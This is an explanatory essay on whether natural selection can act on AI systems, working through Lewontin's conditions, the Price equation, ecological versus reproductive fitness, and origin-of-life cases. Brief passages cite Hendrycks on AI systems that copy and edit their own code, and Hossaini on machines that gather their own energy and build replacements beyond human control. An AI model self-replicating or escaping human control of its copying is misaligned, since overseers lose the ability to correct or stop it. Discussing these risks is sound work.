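# Can natural selection apply to AI systems that are not part of Earth's ecology?

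## What does natural selection require, and what does it mean to fit an environment?

Natural selection is change in a population that occurs because its members differ, offspring inherit the differences, and the differences cause some members to leave more offspring than others. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace developed the idea separately and made it public in 1858, a year before Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*. In one of Darwin's examples, a wolf with longer legs runs faster, catches more prey and is less likely to starve. It is therefore more likely to breed, and its pups tend to have long legs too. Over many generations, long legs go from rare to normal. Biologists explain the vertebrate eye and the origin of new species by the same process acting over much longer periods.

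Hendrycks (2023) argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that natural selection is likely to influence how AI develops. In April 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warned that "evolvable AI" may soon emerge, meaning AI systems whose components, learning rules or conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. The opposing view is that selection works only on things that live among other life on Earth and have adapted together with it, and that AI systems have no such history. Which view is right depends a good deal on what selection requires and on the word "fit", which has two different meanings in biology.

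### Lewontin's three conditions

The most cited modern statement comes from the geneticist Richard Lewontin. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, boiled Darwin's argument down to three principles, which in plain words are:

1. Individuals in a population differ in their form, physiology or behaviour.
2. Different variants survive and reproduce at different rates in different environments.
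3. Parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* points out that in 1978 Lewontin restated the inheritance condition as a resemblance in traits between parents and offspring. For example, long-legged wolves have long-legged pups. This version is easier to work with than the earlier one.

Lewontin deliberately left genes, cells and other species out of these conditions. A population would evolve, he wrote, whether offspring resembled their parents through genes or through culture. He did not require scarcity either. Two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use undergo natural selection if one divides faster. He concluded that "any entities in nature that have variation, reproduction, and heritability may evolve". He did not rely on the words "in nature", and his own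 range ran from molecules before life to whole ecosystems, so the phrase is a weak reason to exclude software. In *Digital Genesis*, Taylor, Dorin and Korb (2015) wrote that the logic seems to apply to any system with the three features, including those on computers. They also warned that many digital systems with all three show a burst of interesting change and then stall, so a population that meets the conditions may start to evolve but not keep producing anything new.

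For natural selection to occur, something in the surroundings must affect how many copies each variant leaves. The features that do this make up the selective environment, and they need not be alive. Darwin described a plant at the edge of a desert struggling against drought, and Lewontin described chemotherapy as an environmental factor that selects against dividing cells.

The difference in reproduction also has to depend on the variation. If lightning kills most of the short-legged wolves in a valley, long legs become more common there, but not because they were useful. Biologists call this kind of chance change drift. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on natural selection stresses that saying only that variants reproduce at different rates does not distinguish selection from drift.

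The philosopher Samir Okasha noticed that a population can meet Lewontin's conditions on average and still not evolve. Suppose some long-legged wolves have many pups that do not take after them, while other long-legged wolves have few pups that do. Long legs go with large litters, and pups resemble their parents on average, yet long legs need not spread, because the wolves with large litters are not the ones passing on their long legs. Okasha therefore proposes asking whether the parents with many offspring are the ones whose offspring carry the trait. Other critics complain that Lewontin left out the struggle for existence, which was central for Darwin. This criticism comes closest to adding an ecological requirement. But the checks on population growth that Darwin had in mind include harsh climate and lack of nesting sites as well as predators and disease, so the added requirement would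 be only that something limits growth, not that organisms share an evolutionary past with their neighbours.

### A worked example

A hypothetical population has two variants, A and B, with 1,000 individuals of each. In every generation, each A leaves 1.1 copies on average and each B leaves 1.0. After one generation there are 1,100 As and 1,000 Bs, so A's share has risen from 50% to 52.4%, even though the number of Bs has not changed. A's share is about 72% after ten generations and about 99% after fifty.

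George Price, a chemist and science journalist who took up evolutionary theory in London, published an equation in 1970 that gives the same answer in a more general form. In the notation of Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, it is

$$\bar{w}\,\Delta\bar{z} = \mathrm{Cov}(w,z) + \mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)$$

Here $z$ is the trait we are interested in, expressed as a number. *The Price equation program* (2018) handles cases with two types by scoring one 1 and the other 0. If each A scores 1 and each B scores 0, the average, $\bar{z}$, is A's share of the population, which starts at 0.5. $\Delta\bar{z}$ is the change in that share, which we want to find. $w$ is the number of copies an individual leaves, either 1.1 or 1.0, and $\bar{w}$ is the average of $w$ across the population, 1.05.

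The selection term, $\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)$, is the covariance of copies and trait, which measures how much the two vary together. It equals the average of $wz$ minus the product of the averages of $w$ and $z$. The average of $wz$ is half of 1.1, or 0.55, and the product of the averages is 1.05 × 0.5 = 0.525, so the covariance is 0.025.

The transmission term, $\mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)$, measures the average difference between parents and their own offspring, with more weight for parents that leave more offspring. In the example every copy is faithful, so this term is zero. Dividing 0.025 by 1.05 gives 0.0238, so A's share rises from 50% to 52.4%, as before.

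The transmission term matters as soon as copying is imperfect. If one in every 22 copies of A comes out as a B, then 50 of the 1,100 copies of A are Bs. That leaves 1,050 of each type, so their proportions don't change. The selection term is still 0.025, but a transmission term of −0.025 cancels it. Okasha counts this as a population under natural selection that does not evolve.

Some biologists have little patience with the Price equation because it follows from definitions alone and so cannot be wrong. Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues compared it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's advice that to win you must score one more goal than your opponent. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, replied that this is exactly what a child learning football needs to know, meaning that the equation defines selection and leaves prediction to other models. That seems a fair account of its use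 here. The equation doesn't predict which AI systems will spread, but it shows how little one needs in order to speak of selection. *Chemical Heredity as Group Selection at the Molecular Level* (2018) lists four things: an ancestor population, a descendant population, a trait value for each member, and a record of which descendant came from which ancestor. Price himself thought selection could apply to collections of inanimate objects.

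Gardner, however, keeps the phrase "natural selection" for cases where the thing under selection is a biological organism. On that usage, AI systems could undergo selection but never natural selection. This is a legitimate way to use the words, but it doesn't change the arithmetic. A variant that starts at half the population and leaves 1.1 copies for every 1.0 its rival leaves will make up 52.4% after one generation, whether it is a bacterium or a file.

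### Two meanings of "fit"

The $w$ in the equation is reproductive fitness, the number of offspring or copies a variant can expect to leave in a given environment. The actual number also depends on luck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* explains that most philosophers of biology treat fitness as a disposition, which an unlucky organism may never get to show, just as a fragile glass may never break. Fitness also depends on the environment, so the long-legged wolf has no advantage where the prey cannot run.

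Ecological fit, by contrast, is how well a thing's way of living matches, and helps to sustain, the community of living things around it. Ecologists call a species' place in such a community its niche, meaning what it eats, what eats it, and the conditions it needs. Species that have lived side by side for a long time often adjust to one another, which is called co-adaptation. For example, a flower with a deep tube and the long-tongued moth that pollinates it have adapted to each other.

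This second meaning is closer to ordinary English and has had serious defenders, but it is hard to measure. If the fitter organism is the one that better solves the problems it faces in its environment, someone has to list the problems and score the solutions, and the list may be endless. Biologists mostly abandoned this meaning and counted offspring instead. Peacock (2011) argued for bringing the broader notion back and distinguished three kinds of ecological fitness: the ability to compete, the ability to cooperate, and the ability to construct, which evolutionary theory has neglected.

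Ecological fit and reproductive success often go together, since a plant whose pollinators visit it reliably will set more seed. But either can occur without the other. A worker honeybee pollinates the plants around its hive and feeds its colony, but usually leaves no offspring of its own. (Workers pass on their genes through the queen, which is why there are still workers.) Tumour cells reproduce well but fit their environment poorly, since they multiply faster than their neighbours, crowd them out and may kill the body they all live in. Lewontin, a leading evolutionary biologist, nevertheless listed tumour growth as a form of natural selection among cells, so he was willing to use the term even where the successful variant damages its surroundings. His example does not settle the whole dispute, because tumour cells descend from a long line of living things.

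In Price's equation, ecological fit, or a good match with the neighbours, can matter only by changing $w$, the number of copies. Anyone who thinks that AI falls outside natural selection because it lacks ecological fit must therefore either show that copying rates cannot differ without such fit or use a definition of "selection" that requires more than Price's equation does.

Some of the confusion comes from the phrase "survival of the fittest", which the philosopher Herbert Spencer, not Darwin, coined after reading the *Origin*, according to the Darwin Correspondence Project. Wallace complained to Darwin in a letter of 2 July 1866 that intelligent readers kept missing how automatic natural selection was. He thought the term "natural selection" was partly to blame because it suggested someone choosing, and he preferred Spencer's phrase. In his reply three days later, published by the Darwin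 Correspondence Project, Darwin agreed about the phrase's advantages but objected that it could not serve as a noun governing a verb.

The word choice in "survival of the fittest" is a bigger problem than the grammar. "Fittest" suggests the strongest animal, or the one best suited to its place, but the theory needs only the one that leaves the most copies. "Survival" is also misleading, because every B in the worked example left a copy of itself and B's share of the population still fell.

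### Natural and artificial selection

Darwin kept his own term because, as he told Wallace in the same letter, he had thought it a great advantage to connect natural selection with artificial selection, in which people decide which variants reproduce. The *Origin* begins with the breeding of farm animals and pigeons. Breeders had known for generations that if you mate only the birds with the finest plumage, the next generation has finer plumage. Darwin asked what would happen if something other than a breeder determined which birds mated.

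Darwin also saw that breeders often have no plan. Alvarez Tostado Reyes, Juárez-Barrera and Bueno-Hernández (2026), in *The concepts of "domestication" and "artificial selection"*, trace how he distinguished methodical selection, where the breeder aims at a particular result, from unconscious selection, where people preserve the animals they value and the breed changes in ways nobody intended. He thought unconscious selection might have done more to shape domestic breeds. It is also hard to separate from natural selection, and the paper describes all three as a continuum. Wallace did not accept evidence from domestic animals as support for the origin of new species.

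Lewontin's conditions hold for pigeons bred by people as well as for wild birds. Bred pigeons vary, chicks resemble their parents, and some birds leave more chicks because of how they look. The breeder's taste is part of the selective environment. So human choice among AI systems does not by itself rule out selection, though it greatly affects what kind of selection occurs. Müller and colleagues make a similar distinction for AI between "breeder" scenarios, where humans set the criteria and control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, where they do not.

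### What counts as a copy or a variant in AI

A model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds, are the most obvious candidate for something that varies and gets copied. They are stored in a file that anyone with access can copy exactly. Developers also make altered versions by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new data. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) describes the resulting lineage as a tree in which every model except the root has exactly one parent and inherits that parent's weights as the starting point for its own training.

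*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) studies such families using records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the main website where developers publish models for others to use. One family descends from IBM's Granite 3.1 and has 147 members over five generations. IBM's model had eighteen children, of which five were fine-tuned versions and the rest were quantizations, which are compressed versions with less precise weights. Only two of the eighteen had children of their own.

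Members of a family resembled one another more than models picked at random did, which is what inheritance should look like. But siblings were more alike than parent and child. Under simple asexual reproduction one would expect the opposite, and Laufer and colleagues conclude that mutations in these families are fast and go in consistent directions, for instance from many languages towards English only. (They measured all this from the descriptions that accompany the models, not from the weights, so it is evidence about how developers label models as much as about the models.)

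They suggest that the models are evolving in response to environmental pressures. They may be right, but a consistent difference between parent and child belongs in Price's transmission term. Showing selection would require evidence that English-only models leave more descendants than multilingual ones because they are English-only. The Granite family shows that some models leave far more descendants than others, but it doesn't show why.

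Prompts, the written instructions that a model receives before it starts work, are another candidate besides weights. They can pass from user to user with small edits. Some AI agents keep notes between sessions that they read later, and a copy of those notes gives another agent the same memories, while an animal's young have to learn most things afresh. The code around the model, which determines what tools it can use and when it runs, is also a candidate. Hendrycks imagines future AI systems that copy and edit their own code, and remarks that evolution depends on the number of generations rather than the number of years. Fifty rounds of editing a prompt might take an afternoon, whereas the fifty generations that took A to 99% would take humans more than a thousand years.

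It is less clear what to count as a copy. It could be a downloaded file, a running instance of the model or a fine-tuned descendant, and the choice can change which model counts as fitter. In the Hugging Face data, the most downloaded model was a detector of explicit images, while the model with the most children was FLUX.1-dev, from Black Forest Labs. Price's equation works with either count. It also works for merged models with several parents because, as Frank explains, each ancestor can get a fraction of the credit for a shared descendant. But anyone who claims that one AI variant is fitter than another has to specify which kind of copy they are counting and in which environment.

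## Why would lack of ecological fit put AI outside natural selection?

The argument that AI falls outside natural selection relies on the ecological meaning of "fit". Two writers between them provide most of its steps, but neither combines them into one argument.

### Fitting in with the community of life

Tom Murphy, a physicist who writes the blog Do the Math, published an essay on evolution in July 2024 as part of *Metastatic Modernity*, a series that compares modern society to a cancer in the community of life. The essay doesn't mention AI. Murphy's rule for evolution is that whatever works gets to stay. Enough individuals must find food and live long enough to reproduce, which he calls the outermost and most obvious layer of "working". The species must also take its nutrients from the cycles in its surroundings and return about as much as it takes. Murphy judges whether a species works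 over something like a million years.

Murphy's main example is the Douglas squirrel, which eats mushrooms, tree seeds and insects and nests in trees. The trees need squirrels to plant their seeds and fungi to exchange nutrients in the soil. Worms that the squirrel may never meet maintain that soil. Murphy concludes that evolution cannot work on the squirrel alone, only on all the species and their relationships at once. He proposes replacing survival of the "fittest" with survival of the "suitably-fitting", which means fitting the whole community of life. A squirrel that remembered every nut it had buried would fail this test, though it would seem fitter than its forgetful neighbours, because new trees grow from forgotten nuts. Without those nuts, there would be no forest and no squirrels after a few decades.

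In a 2026 essay, Simon Mustoe, who writes about what people can learn from ecosystems, argues that AI is not like nature. He argues that ecosystems last because many participants do different jobs and respond slowly enough for the others to adjust, whereas companies use AI to make one part of the system as fast as possible at the expense of the rest. He also thinks that human intelligence comes from a very long relationship with other species, and that most of the information in that relationship will never exist in digital form. Because AI "flies in the face of natural systems", he finds it difficult to imagine it surviving. He makes no claim about whether natural selection applies to AI.

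### The argument in full

Put together and applied to AI, these ideas give roughly the following argument:

1. Natural selection keeps things that fit their environment and removes things that do not.
2. To fit an environment, a thing must belong to the community of life there: it depends on other living things, helps to sustain them and has adapted together with them.
3. AI systems do not belong to any such community.
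4. So AI systems do not fit.
5. Natural selection does not act on things that do not fit.
6. So natural selection does not act on AI systems.

Murphy comes close to saying that fit means belonging to the community of life, and Mustoe comes close to saying that AI does not belong to it. Neither says that natural selection does not act on things that don't fit, and the full argument does not seem to have been published.

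Some writers reach a similar conclusion for other reasons. Oisin Deery (2020), in *Intelligence in humans, non-human animals, and machines*, states that "artificial systems are not shaped by evolutionary forces". He argues that a species' survival needs shape its intelligence, and that it is unclear how to give a machine an equivalent. Economics from the Top Down's *No, AI Does Not Pose an Existential Risk to Humanity* (2023) makes the related argument that competence comes from vast trial and error in an environment. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, report a view among optimists about AI risk that machines will not develop a hunger for dominance because natural selection will not have produced them. These optimists have in mind that people design AI, not that AI lacks a place in the food web.

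The strength of the argument depends on what belonging to the living world is necessary for. It could be necessary for undergoing selection at all, which the conclusion requires. It could instead be necessary for lasting success, so that AI variants might compete and spread for a while but none would endure. This is much closer to what Mustoe wrote, but it is a prediction about how selection will turn out, which implies that AI is subject to selection. The best evidence on that prediction comes from species that have arrived in places where they did not evolve. Someone might also focus more on the organism than on the community, and argue that selection in the proper sense acts only on things that build and maintain themselves.

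### Misfits are selected too

If something must belong to Earth's ecology to undergo selection at all, the argument appears to contradict itself. Its opening claim is that natural selection removes things that do not fit, but a later claim is that natural selection does not act on such things. Removing something is a way of acting on it. If poor fit matters, it results in few or no copies, which means low fitness. Price's equation still includes variants with zero fitness ($w = 0$) in the population average.

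Murphy's squirrel makes the same point. The squirrel with the perfect memory fits badly, and in his telling it counts as a failure. It does not get an exemption. (For the first few decades, in fact, selection would probably favour it, since squirrels that find more of their nuts can raise more young.)

Mustoe gives the example of a holiday rental in Victoria, Australia, where automated pricing raised the price of a week to $4,800 for a guest who had been coming back for ten years. The manager cut the price by 40%. Mustoe takes this as a failure of AI, which seems right, but the failure could also lead to selection against this variant of the software. If enough managers got tired of overruling the program and switched to one that treated regular guests better, the old program would become rarer because of how it behaves.

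AI systems would be exempt from natural selection only if the number of copies each variant leaves were unrelated to its traits, so that the covariance in Price's equation was zero. Lack of ecological fit could not cause this on its own. Even if all AI systems were equally foreign to the living world, differences in their price, speed or accuracy could still make some spread faster than others.

### Which environment?

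The premise about fit is partly right. In an entry for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher of biology Robert Brandon defines natural selection as differential reproduction due to differential fitness "within a common selective environment", which makes fitness depend on an environment. Whether this excludes AI systems outside Earth's ecology depends on what he means by an environment.

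Jeler (2024), in *Environments, Populations, and Natural Selection*, sets out three notions that Brandon distinguishes:

- The external environment is everything outside the organisms, living or not.
- The ecological environment is the part of this that affects how many offspring a given type can expect.
- The selective environment is the part that affects the types differently, and so changes their expected success relative to one another.

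Jeler illustrates the difference with a hill that has a sunny south side and a shady north side. To use invented numbers, suppose each plant of type X leaves six seedlings in the sun and three in the shade, while each plant of type Y leaves four in the sun and two in the shade. Both types do twice as well in the sun, so sunlight matters ecologically. But X leaves one and a half times as many seedlings as Y on either side, so the hill is a single selective environment. If X did only slightly better than Y in the sun but much better in the shade, the two sides would be different selective environments.

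The same distinctions apply to software. Suppose the price of electricity doubles and companies run half as many copies of every model. This changes the ecological environment but not the models' relative success. If companies instead drop the largest models and keep the small ones, the price of electricity is part of the selective environment. The forest outside the data centre belongs to the external environment in both cases. It would become part of the selective environment only if it affected some models more than others.

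Brandon also uses the idea to say when selection is absent. He imagines two genotypes of a plant that grow equally well in the same soil. By chance, more seeds of one genotype land on soil with high levels of lead, and those plants leave fewer offspring. He counts this as a type of drift because the soil caused the result, not any difference between the plants. Similarly, if two equally good chatbots happen to launch in different countries and one country bans all chatbots, the other chatbot will spread further, but not because of any trait of its own.

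Brandon requires every claim about selection to refer to one homogeneous environment. Roberta Millstein objects, and argues that each claim should refer to one population instead, even if that population lives in a mixed environment. Jeler finds her criticism useful but her arguments for the alternative inconclusive. On either view, the environment can contain non-living things, and the population need not have a long history in it.

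The defender is right that nothing is fit in general. But a language model's inability to leave copies in a forest doesn't put it outside natural selection, just as a squirrel's inability to leave copies on a server doesn't put squirrels outside it. Fitness depends on an environment. To conclude that it depends on the community of life, one must also assume that the living community is the only environment that counts. Murphy comes nearest to saying this when he writes that evolution "has no choice but to operate in conjunction with life", but his examples show only that the living community is a very large part of a squirrel's environment.

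The philosopher Daniel Dennett took nearly the opposite position. *Evolution at the Origins of Life?* (2024) describes his view that natural selection is "substrate neutral", meaning that it applies to anything with the right logic, whatever it is made of, and that this includes almost everything in some way. Brandon is stricter and insists on lineages. A kindergarten class choosing between coloured candies is not an example of natural selection, because the candies have no descendants. By that standard, a person's choice of one chatbot over another is evolutionary only if copies or modified versions descend from the chosen one.

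### The first replicators

The most serious objection to the membership condition comes from the origin of life. *The ecology–evolution continuum and the origin of life* (2023) explains that life as we know it is too complex to have come directly from non-living matter, so something much simpler must have arisen first and then accumulated complexity. Many researchers think it involved RNA, a relative of DNA that can carry genetic information and also speed up chemical reactions, as proteins do. *What Does "the RNA World" Mean to "the Origin of Life"?* describes a simple version of this idea, in which a pool fills with random RNA molecules. They serve as templates for new copies without help from enzymes, and they compete for raw materials. If one of them happens to promote the copying of RNA, it can spread.

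There are no trees or worms in this pool. If natural selection acted only on members of an established living community, it could not have acted on these molecules. Without selection, they could hardly have developed into a living community, so evolution would never have started.

Nobody knows whether life began this way. One difficulty has been that the known RNA molecules that could copy RNA were too large and complicated to turn up by chance. Gianni, Kwok and colleagues (2026), in *A small polymerase ribozyme that can synthesize itself and its complementary strand*, reported one only 45 letters long that can make both itself and the matching strand that serves as its template. Rivas-Santisteban (2026), in *Abiogenesis as the origin of adaptive evolution*, points out that it still needs people to intervene in two steps.

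The objection does not depend on RNA, though. According to *Chemical roots of biological evolution* (2017), Darwinian evolution must have started with the first population of living cells at the latest. Those cells had one another but no older community of life to fit into.

Rivas-Santisteban disagrees with the usual story in a way that might seem to help the defender. He denies that there was any natural selection before life. If an ancient ocean turned acidic and destroyed the less stable chemicals in it, its composition would change, but nothing would inherit anything, so no adaptation would follow. He proposes to look for the beginning of selection by measuring heritability as a slope:

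$$h = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(z', z)}{\mathrm{Var}(z)}$$

Here $z$ is a trait in the parents, $z'$ is the same trait in their offspring, and $\mathrm{Var}(z)$ measures how much the parents differ in that trait. If parents scoring 1, 2 and 3 have offspring scoring 1, 2 and 3, the slope is 1. If all three have offspring that score 2, the slope is 0, and the best parent's offspring don't inherit its advantage, however many there are. In Rivas-Santisteban's account, life and selection begin together, when a chemical system first passes on traits reliably enough to preserve differences but imperfectly enough to produce new ones.

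These are the requirements of heredity and variation, and a molecule can meet them without neighbours of another kind. On this account, "AI is not alive" is also a poor reason to deny that AI undergoes selection. If life starts when selection starts, we must know whether a system undergoes selection before we can decide whether it is alive.

A defender might answer that the first replicators count as members of the living world because they founded it. But they became founders only because of what happened later. Imagine two pools of replicating molecules on the early Earth, in which the better copiers spread in the same way. One pool dries up after a month and the other gives rise to all life. It would be odd to say that natural selection took place only in the pool that survived, when the same thing was going on in both during that month.

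Selection can begin before neighbours are adapted to each other, and can then produce that adaptation. Mizuuchi, Furubayashi and Ichihashi (2022) started with one kind of RNA, which evolved into several coexisting lineages of hosts and parasites (*Evolutionary transition from a single RNA replicator to a multiple replicator network*).

Brandon considers a similar restriction, defining heredity in terms of genes, and rejects it because the theory would then not apply to the earliest life, to culture or to life elsewhere in the universe. He calls these consequences unacceptable and unnecessary. A rule that required membership in Earth's ecology would also exclude at least life elsewhere in the universe. Biologists who found competing microbes on Mars would have to say that the microbes were not subject to natural selection, or explain why selection can apply to a Martian community but not to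 a community of programs.

### How much of this is about a word?

The best defense of excluding AI for lack of ecological fit is to argue about what "natural selection" means, rather than about how the mechanism works. A defender can propose that the term should mean the historical process that produced the mutually adjusted life on Earth. This definition includes the first replicators, because they started that process, but excludes AI systems even if they vary, inherit traits and multiply at different rates.

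There is some reason to think that lack of ecological fit puts AI outside natural selection. As Jeler notes, Darwin proposed natural selection to explain the fit between organisms and their surroundings, and population geneticists later narrowed "fitness" to reproduction in a specified environment. According to a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on fitness, if fitness is only a rate of reproduction, then the theory does not describe how well organisms are adapted to where they live, and something else must explain why some types increase.

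Even Lewontin, whose three conditions make no mention of ecology, disliked the picture of passive organisms facing a fixed environment. Fromhage (2022), in *Biological adaptation in light of the Lewontin–Williams (a)symmetry*, reproduces the pair of equations that he used instead:

$$\frac{dO}{dt} = f(O, E) \qquad \frac{dE}{dt} = g(O, E)$$

$O$ stands for the organisms and $E$ for the environment, and the rate at which each changes depends on both. A beaver's dam, for example, creates a pond, and life in a pond then favours some beavers over others. The equations do not require $E$ to be alive or this mutual influence to have gone on for any particular length of time. Someone who considers the mutual influence central to Darwin's discovery may still feel that users downloading one chatbot rather than another is too limited a process to be called natural selection.

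As a proposal about terminology, this is as acceptable as Gardner's, which reserves "natural selection" for biological organisms. Brandon remarks, about a different dispute over the definition, that people can define natural selection differently and still agree on all the facts, in which case they have to choose a definition on grounds such as simplicity. Much of the present dispute is also about what to call a process, and the name doesn't change the process's effects.

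The dispute is about more than words when someone draws a conclusion from the name. The optimists in *The Selfish Machine* expect AI to lack certain drives because natural selection will not have produced it. That inference works only if AI is not subject to the process that favours whatever spreads, and defining "natural selection" more narrowly does not change whether it is. Selection among AI systems might never lead to the kind of mutual adjustment that Murphy admires in a forest, but finding out would require looking at AI systems and their surroundings.

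### Does selection need organisms that maintain themselves?

The version of the argument that concerns organisms has more theory behind it. In the 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced the term *autopoiesis*, or self-making, for what they thought distinguished living things from everything else. A cell's metabolism produces proteins, fats and nucleic acids. These work properly only under the right chemical conditions, which the cell's membrane maintains by controlling what enters and leaves. The membrane itself consists of fats and proteins that the cell has made. If this cycle breaks down, the cell dies.

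In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, the biologist Johannes Jaeger (2023) uses this idea to argue that AI systems are not agents. Nobody gives an organism its first goal, which is to keep itself going, whereas an algorithm gets its task, data and computer from somebody else. Jaeger accepts that a program could imitate a self-making system, but says that no AI method in use works that way.

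Jaeger's paper is mostly about agency and intelligence, but he also argues that evolution depends on a kind of continuity. Organisms have to pass their self-maintaining organisation on to their offspring, and he considers this essential for "(open-ended) evolution" of physical systems by natural selection. His brackets leave the claim ambiguous. If he means that only self-maintaining things can keep evolving new forms indefinitely, he may be right, and Taylor, Dorin and Korb observed that many digital systems stall after a promising start. The claim is much harder to defend if he means that nothing else can undergo selection at all.

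One argument for the stronger claim is based on a puzzle that the chemist Manfred Eigen described. A long genome needs enzymes to copy it accurately, but a cell can make those enzymes only if it already has a long genome. Without them, errors accumulate until nothing useful passes to the next generation. Living cells avoid this because the whole cell reproduces, enzymes included, so according to this argument, the thing that evolves must be the self-maintaining cell and not a bare molecule. But the puzzle shows only that something has to keep inheritance accurate enough. For AI, computers do this by checking files for errors when they store and copy them, so the files do not have to build the computers.

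*Modelling the Threat from AI* (Hossaini, 2025) contrasts viruses with bacteria to show what makes something alive. A virus is inert outside a cell and reproduces only inside one. Yet viruses evolve by natural selection, which is one reason people need new flu vaccines. The usual answer is that a virus borrows the organisation of its host, so a self-maintaining organism is still involved. By that reasoning, AI systems qualify too, because they borrow the organisation of the people who pay for the electricity, replace the broken disks and copy the files, and those people are self-maintaining organisms. Anyone who refuses to count borrowed organisation must also exclude viruses from natural selection, which few biologists would accept.

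The philosopher Denis Walsh also wants to put the organism back at the centre of evolution, but his account of selection makes AI harder to exclude. Dupré, in *D. M. Walsh's Organisms, Agency, and Evolution*, explains that Walsh regards natural selection as a "higher order effect", no more than the sum of all the births, deaths and reproductions in a population. Similarly, the pressure of a gas is only the combined effect of the impacts of individual molecules, though physicists can predict it precisely. If selection is only such a sum, one can add up the copying and deletion of AI models in the same way. Walsh attributes adaptation, rather than selection, to organisms' ability to adjust as they develop and to pass the adjustments on. AI models might lack that ability and still undergo selection among the improvements their engineers make.

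Not all biologists accept that agency should have this role. DiFrisco and Gawne (2024), in *Biological agency*, call it "theoretically unsound" to claim that neither bodily mechanisms nor adaptation by natural selection can explain the agency of organisms. (DiFrisco also helped develop the notion of continuity that Jaeger relies on, so the two sides share many ideas.) If selection does help explain how organisms came to pursue goals, it would be strange to make pursuing goals a condition of selection. Niche Construction's *The agency of organisms* describes a more modest view, that the activities of organisms are a major source of differences in fitness, which is compatible with selection among things that do very little.

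Researchers in artificial life, who build lifelike systems out of software and other materials, have long studied evolution and ecology separately. *From Text to Life* (Nisioti, Glanois and colleagues, 2024) describes an evolutionary tradition, in which researchers look for multiplication, variation and heredity, and an ecological one, inspired by Varela, in which they look for individuals that can maintain themselves when disturbed. The paper adds that many people think digital agents cannot maintain themselves in the sense of managing their own matter and energy. A system that cannot do this could still meet the evolutionary criteria.

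The differences that Jaeger lists between organisms and algorithms therefore need to be considered separately for agency and for selection. Whether a system sets its own goals bears on agency, but it affects selection only if it changes how many copies the system leaves. Jaeger sees the separation of software from hardware as one of the main obstacles to agency in machines, but it is closer to an advantage for selection, because the same file can run unaltered on thousands of computers. Jaeger's third difference is that organisms face open-ended problems, while an algorithm works within a world that its programmers and data have defined. This could limit how far AI variants evolve without people to supply new tasks and designs, but it does not prevent one existing variant from outcompeting another.

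Whether an AI system can maintain itself affects who controls its selection. A company can stop copying a model that depends on it for electricity and hardware. Hossaini worries about machines that could collect their own energy and build their own replacements. He thinks they could spread like zebra mussels even if they had no intelligence, and he recommends engineering standards that would forbid machines from drawing energy directly from their environment.

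## Is natural selection more than a contest with winners and losers?

In *The Origin of Species*, Darwin devoted a chapter to the struggle for existence, but he warned that he was using the phrase "in a large and metaphorical sense". It included one living thing's dependence on another, and success in leaving offspring as well as staying alive. Two hungry dogs fighting over food are struggling in the ordinary sense. A plant at the edge of a desert has no opponent, and Darwin thought it more accurate to say that it depends on moisture than that it struggles. Mistletoe depends on the tree it grows on and on the birds that spread its seeds, and it also competes with other mistletoe seedlings on the same branch.

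Darwin's chapter on the struggle for existence includes the words "Competition universal" in its opening summary, and he thought the struggle was most severe between members of the same species. But his version of the struggle leaves plenty of room for cooperation, unlike the popular picture of a fight with one survivor.

Someone who thinks of natural selection as a fight may doubt that it happens among AI systems that are all becoming more common. Others, who think of it as mostly cooperation, may expect AI systems to evolve to get along with people.

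### Private gains and shared losses

Murphy complains in his essay on Do the Math that modern culture overemphasises the competitive side of evolution. He accepts that arms races between species have driven a great deal of change, but he thinks that nobody wins in a complex community of life, and that anyone who seems to be winning is probably losing more slowly. He points out that the cells of a healthy body work together, and argues that a predator with the best eyesight, hearing and every other advantage would wipe out its prey and then starve.

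His squirrel that remembers every nut is a good test of this claim. Suppose it raises 1.1 young for every 1.0 that a forgetful squirrel raises. Every squirrel in the valley suffers from the resulting shortage of trees. If both kinds suffer equally, the shortage doesn't change which leaves more young, and perfect memory keeps spreading until the forest fails.

In *Evolution and Natural Selection*, a chapter of his textbook on the philosophy of biology, Godfrey-Smith (2014) stresses that local, short-term advantage drives evolutionary change, without any foresight. Forgetful squirrels plant trees by leaving some of their buried nuts uneaten. For selection to keep squirrels forgetful, the loss of trees would have to fall more heavily on the squirrels that cause it. That could happen if squirrels and their descendants stayed close to the trees they had planted. It could also happen if whole valleys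 lost their forests and forgetful squirrels from elsewhere moved in once the trees had grown back, though neither condition is guaranteed.

### Selection when everyone gains

Selection can occur even when every type is increasing, as Lewontin's example of bacteria in surplus broth shows. Suppose a flask of this broth holds 100 bacteria of type A and 100 of type B. In every generation, each A leaves 1.5 copies on average and each B leaves 1.2, and neither type affects the other.

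| Generation | Number of As | Number of Bs | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 1 | 150 | 120 | 56% |
| 2 | 225 | 144 | 61% |
| 3 | 338 | 173 | 66% |
| 4 | 506 | 207 | 71% |
| 5 | 759 | 249 | 75% |

The Bs more than double. They would have reached 249 even without any As in the flask, so the As have not reduced their number. Yet A's share has risen from a half to three quarters because the two types have a heritable difference in how fast they multiply, and that difference is all that Lewontin's conditions require.

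The shares follow a rule that biologists call the replicator dynamics. Godfrey-Smith gives it as

$$p' = \frac{p\,W_A}{p\,W_A + (1-p)\,W_B}$$

where $p$ is A's share now, $p'$ is its share in the next generation, and $W_A$ and $W_B$ are the average numbers of offspring. In the first generation $p\,W_A$ is 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 and $(1-p)\,W_B$ is 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6, so A's new share is 0.75 / 1.35, or 56%. The rule assumes that both types copy themselves exactly and that nobody arrives from outside. It has no separate term for harm that one type does to the other. If there is any, it is already in the values of $W_A$ and $W_B$.

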